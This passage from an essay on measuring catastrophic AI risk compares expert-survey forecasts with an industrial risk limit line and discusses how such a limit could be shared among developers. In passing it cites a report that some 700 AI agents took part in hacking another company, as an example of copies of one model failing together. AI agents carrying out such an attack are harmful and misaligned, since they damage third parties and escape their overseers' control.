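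Casualty thresholds in surveys also mix deaths with money. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have a more than 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if nothing changed. Examples of such an outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Those two thresholds are equal only if a death counts as $100,000, whereas California's thresholds imply $20 million per casualty. An expert who expects an expensive computer failure and one who expects a million deaths can give the same answer, so it would be wrong to plot that answer as a frequency of deaths.

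The 18 probabilities can't be added up either, because the experts may have counted the same event under several headings. A single cyberattack, for example, might count as a dangerous capability, a weapon and a result of competition between companies. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% probability, there would be an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030, but that calculation ignores any such overlap.

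### Points for a limit line

Some forecasts give both coordinates of a point on the diagram. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters from May and June 2026. The survey covered an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. For the catastrophe, it distinguished between slow progress, in which AI still assists human workers, and rapid progress, in which AI matches the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

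The next table spreads the median expert forecasts evenly over the years to 2050 and compares them with the British line, 0.01/N.

| AI-driven event | Forecast by 2050 | Average frequency | British line | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or more deaths, or $100 billion in damage | 62% | 1 in 25 years | 1 in 5,000 years | 200 |
| Over 10% of humanity, slow progress | 1% | 1 in 2,400 years | 1 in 82 billion years | 34 million |
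| Over 10% of humanity, rapid progress | 5% | 1 in 480 years | 1 in 82 billion years | 170 million |

A straight line from the smaller event to the larger one has a slope of −0.27 for slow progress and −0.18 for rapid progress. Both are flatter than the curve for wars, which has a slope of −0.41. If the forecasts are right, nearly all the expected deaths from AI come from the largest disasters, and people could learn little about the total from a century of minor accidents.

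This curve is very rough. The first event may involve no deaths, and the medians for different questions need not come from the same expert. Comparing the curve with the British line also applies a rule for one industrial activity to a worldwide technology. At 50 deaths, the curve should instead be compared with all British major hazard sites together. If each of the roughly 1,400 sites were exactly at the limit, accidents with 50 or more deaths would happen about once every four years, more often than the AI event in the forecast.

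A regulator setting a limit line for AI would first have to decide whether it applies to one model, one company or the whole industry. If the limit applied to each company, 20 companies at the limit would together pose nearly 20 times that risk, and a company could double its allowance by splitting in two. For a hazard that can kill everyone, a worldwide ceiling divided among developers makes more sense. If the ceiling were 1 in a million per year, each of 20 equal shares would be 1 in 20 million per year. No developer could demonstrate a risk that small from any operating record.

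Dividing a risk ceiling also requires knowing how closely failures are linked. Copies of one model share its faults, so they can fail together, as a reactor's safety systems can when their cables run through the same room. The Los Angeles Times reports that in summer 2026, some 700 AI agents at OpenAI took part in hacking another company. An analyst who assumed the agents would fail independently would have judged a joint attack practically impossible.

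Someone also has to decide which disasters to attribute to AI. A pandemic from a virus that a terrorist designed with a chatbot could count as terrorism, disease or AI, much as the crash at Great Heck counts as a road or a rail accident depending on who draws the curve. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel disagreed on this point. Some forecasters thought AI was becoming so involved in every path to disaster that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine, while others thought the dangers that don't involve AI were substantial in their own right.

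The frequency will also change too quickly to measure. In the panel's median forecast, rapid AI progress makes a catastrophe by 2050 five times as likely. A risk limit for chemical plants can rely on decades of data on how often valves and tanks fail, but each new AI model may be able to do things that no earlier model could.

Forecasts of smaller disasters, at the left-hand end of the curve, are easier to check, and the results may tell us something about the larger ones. Harford describes a project involving Philip Tetlock, a researcher on forecasting, in which AI systems predict the chance of AI disasters of many sizes, from the loss of a thousand lives to the loss of a tenth of humanity. For about a billion deaths, the project's forecast is below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also made a testable forecast, which implies a roughly 31% chance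 of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2035. If no such event has happened by then, the forecast will still look reasonable, because it gave that outcome a roughly 69% chance.
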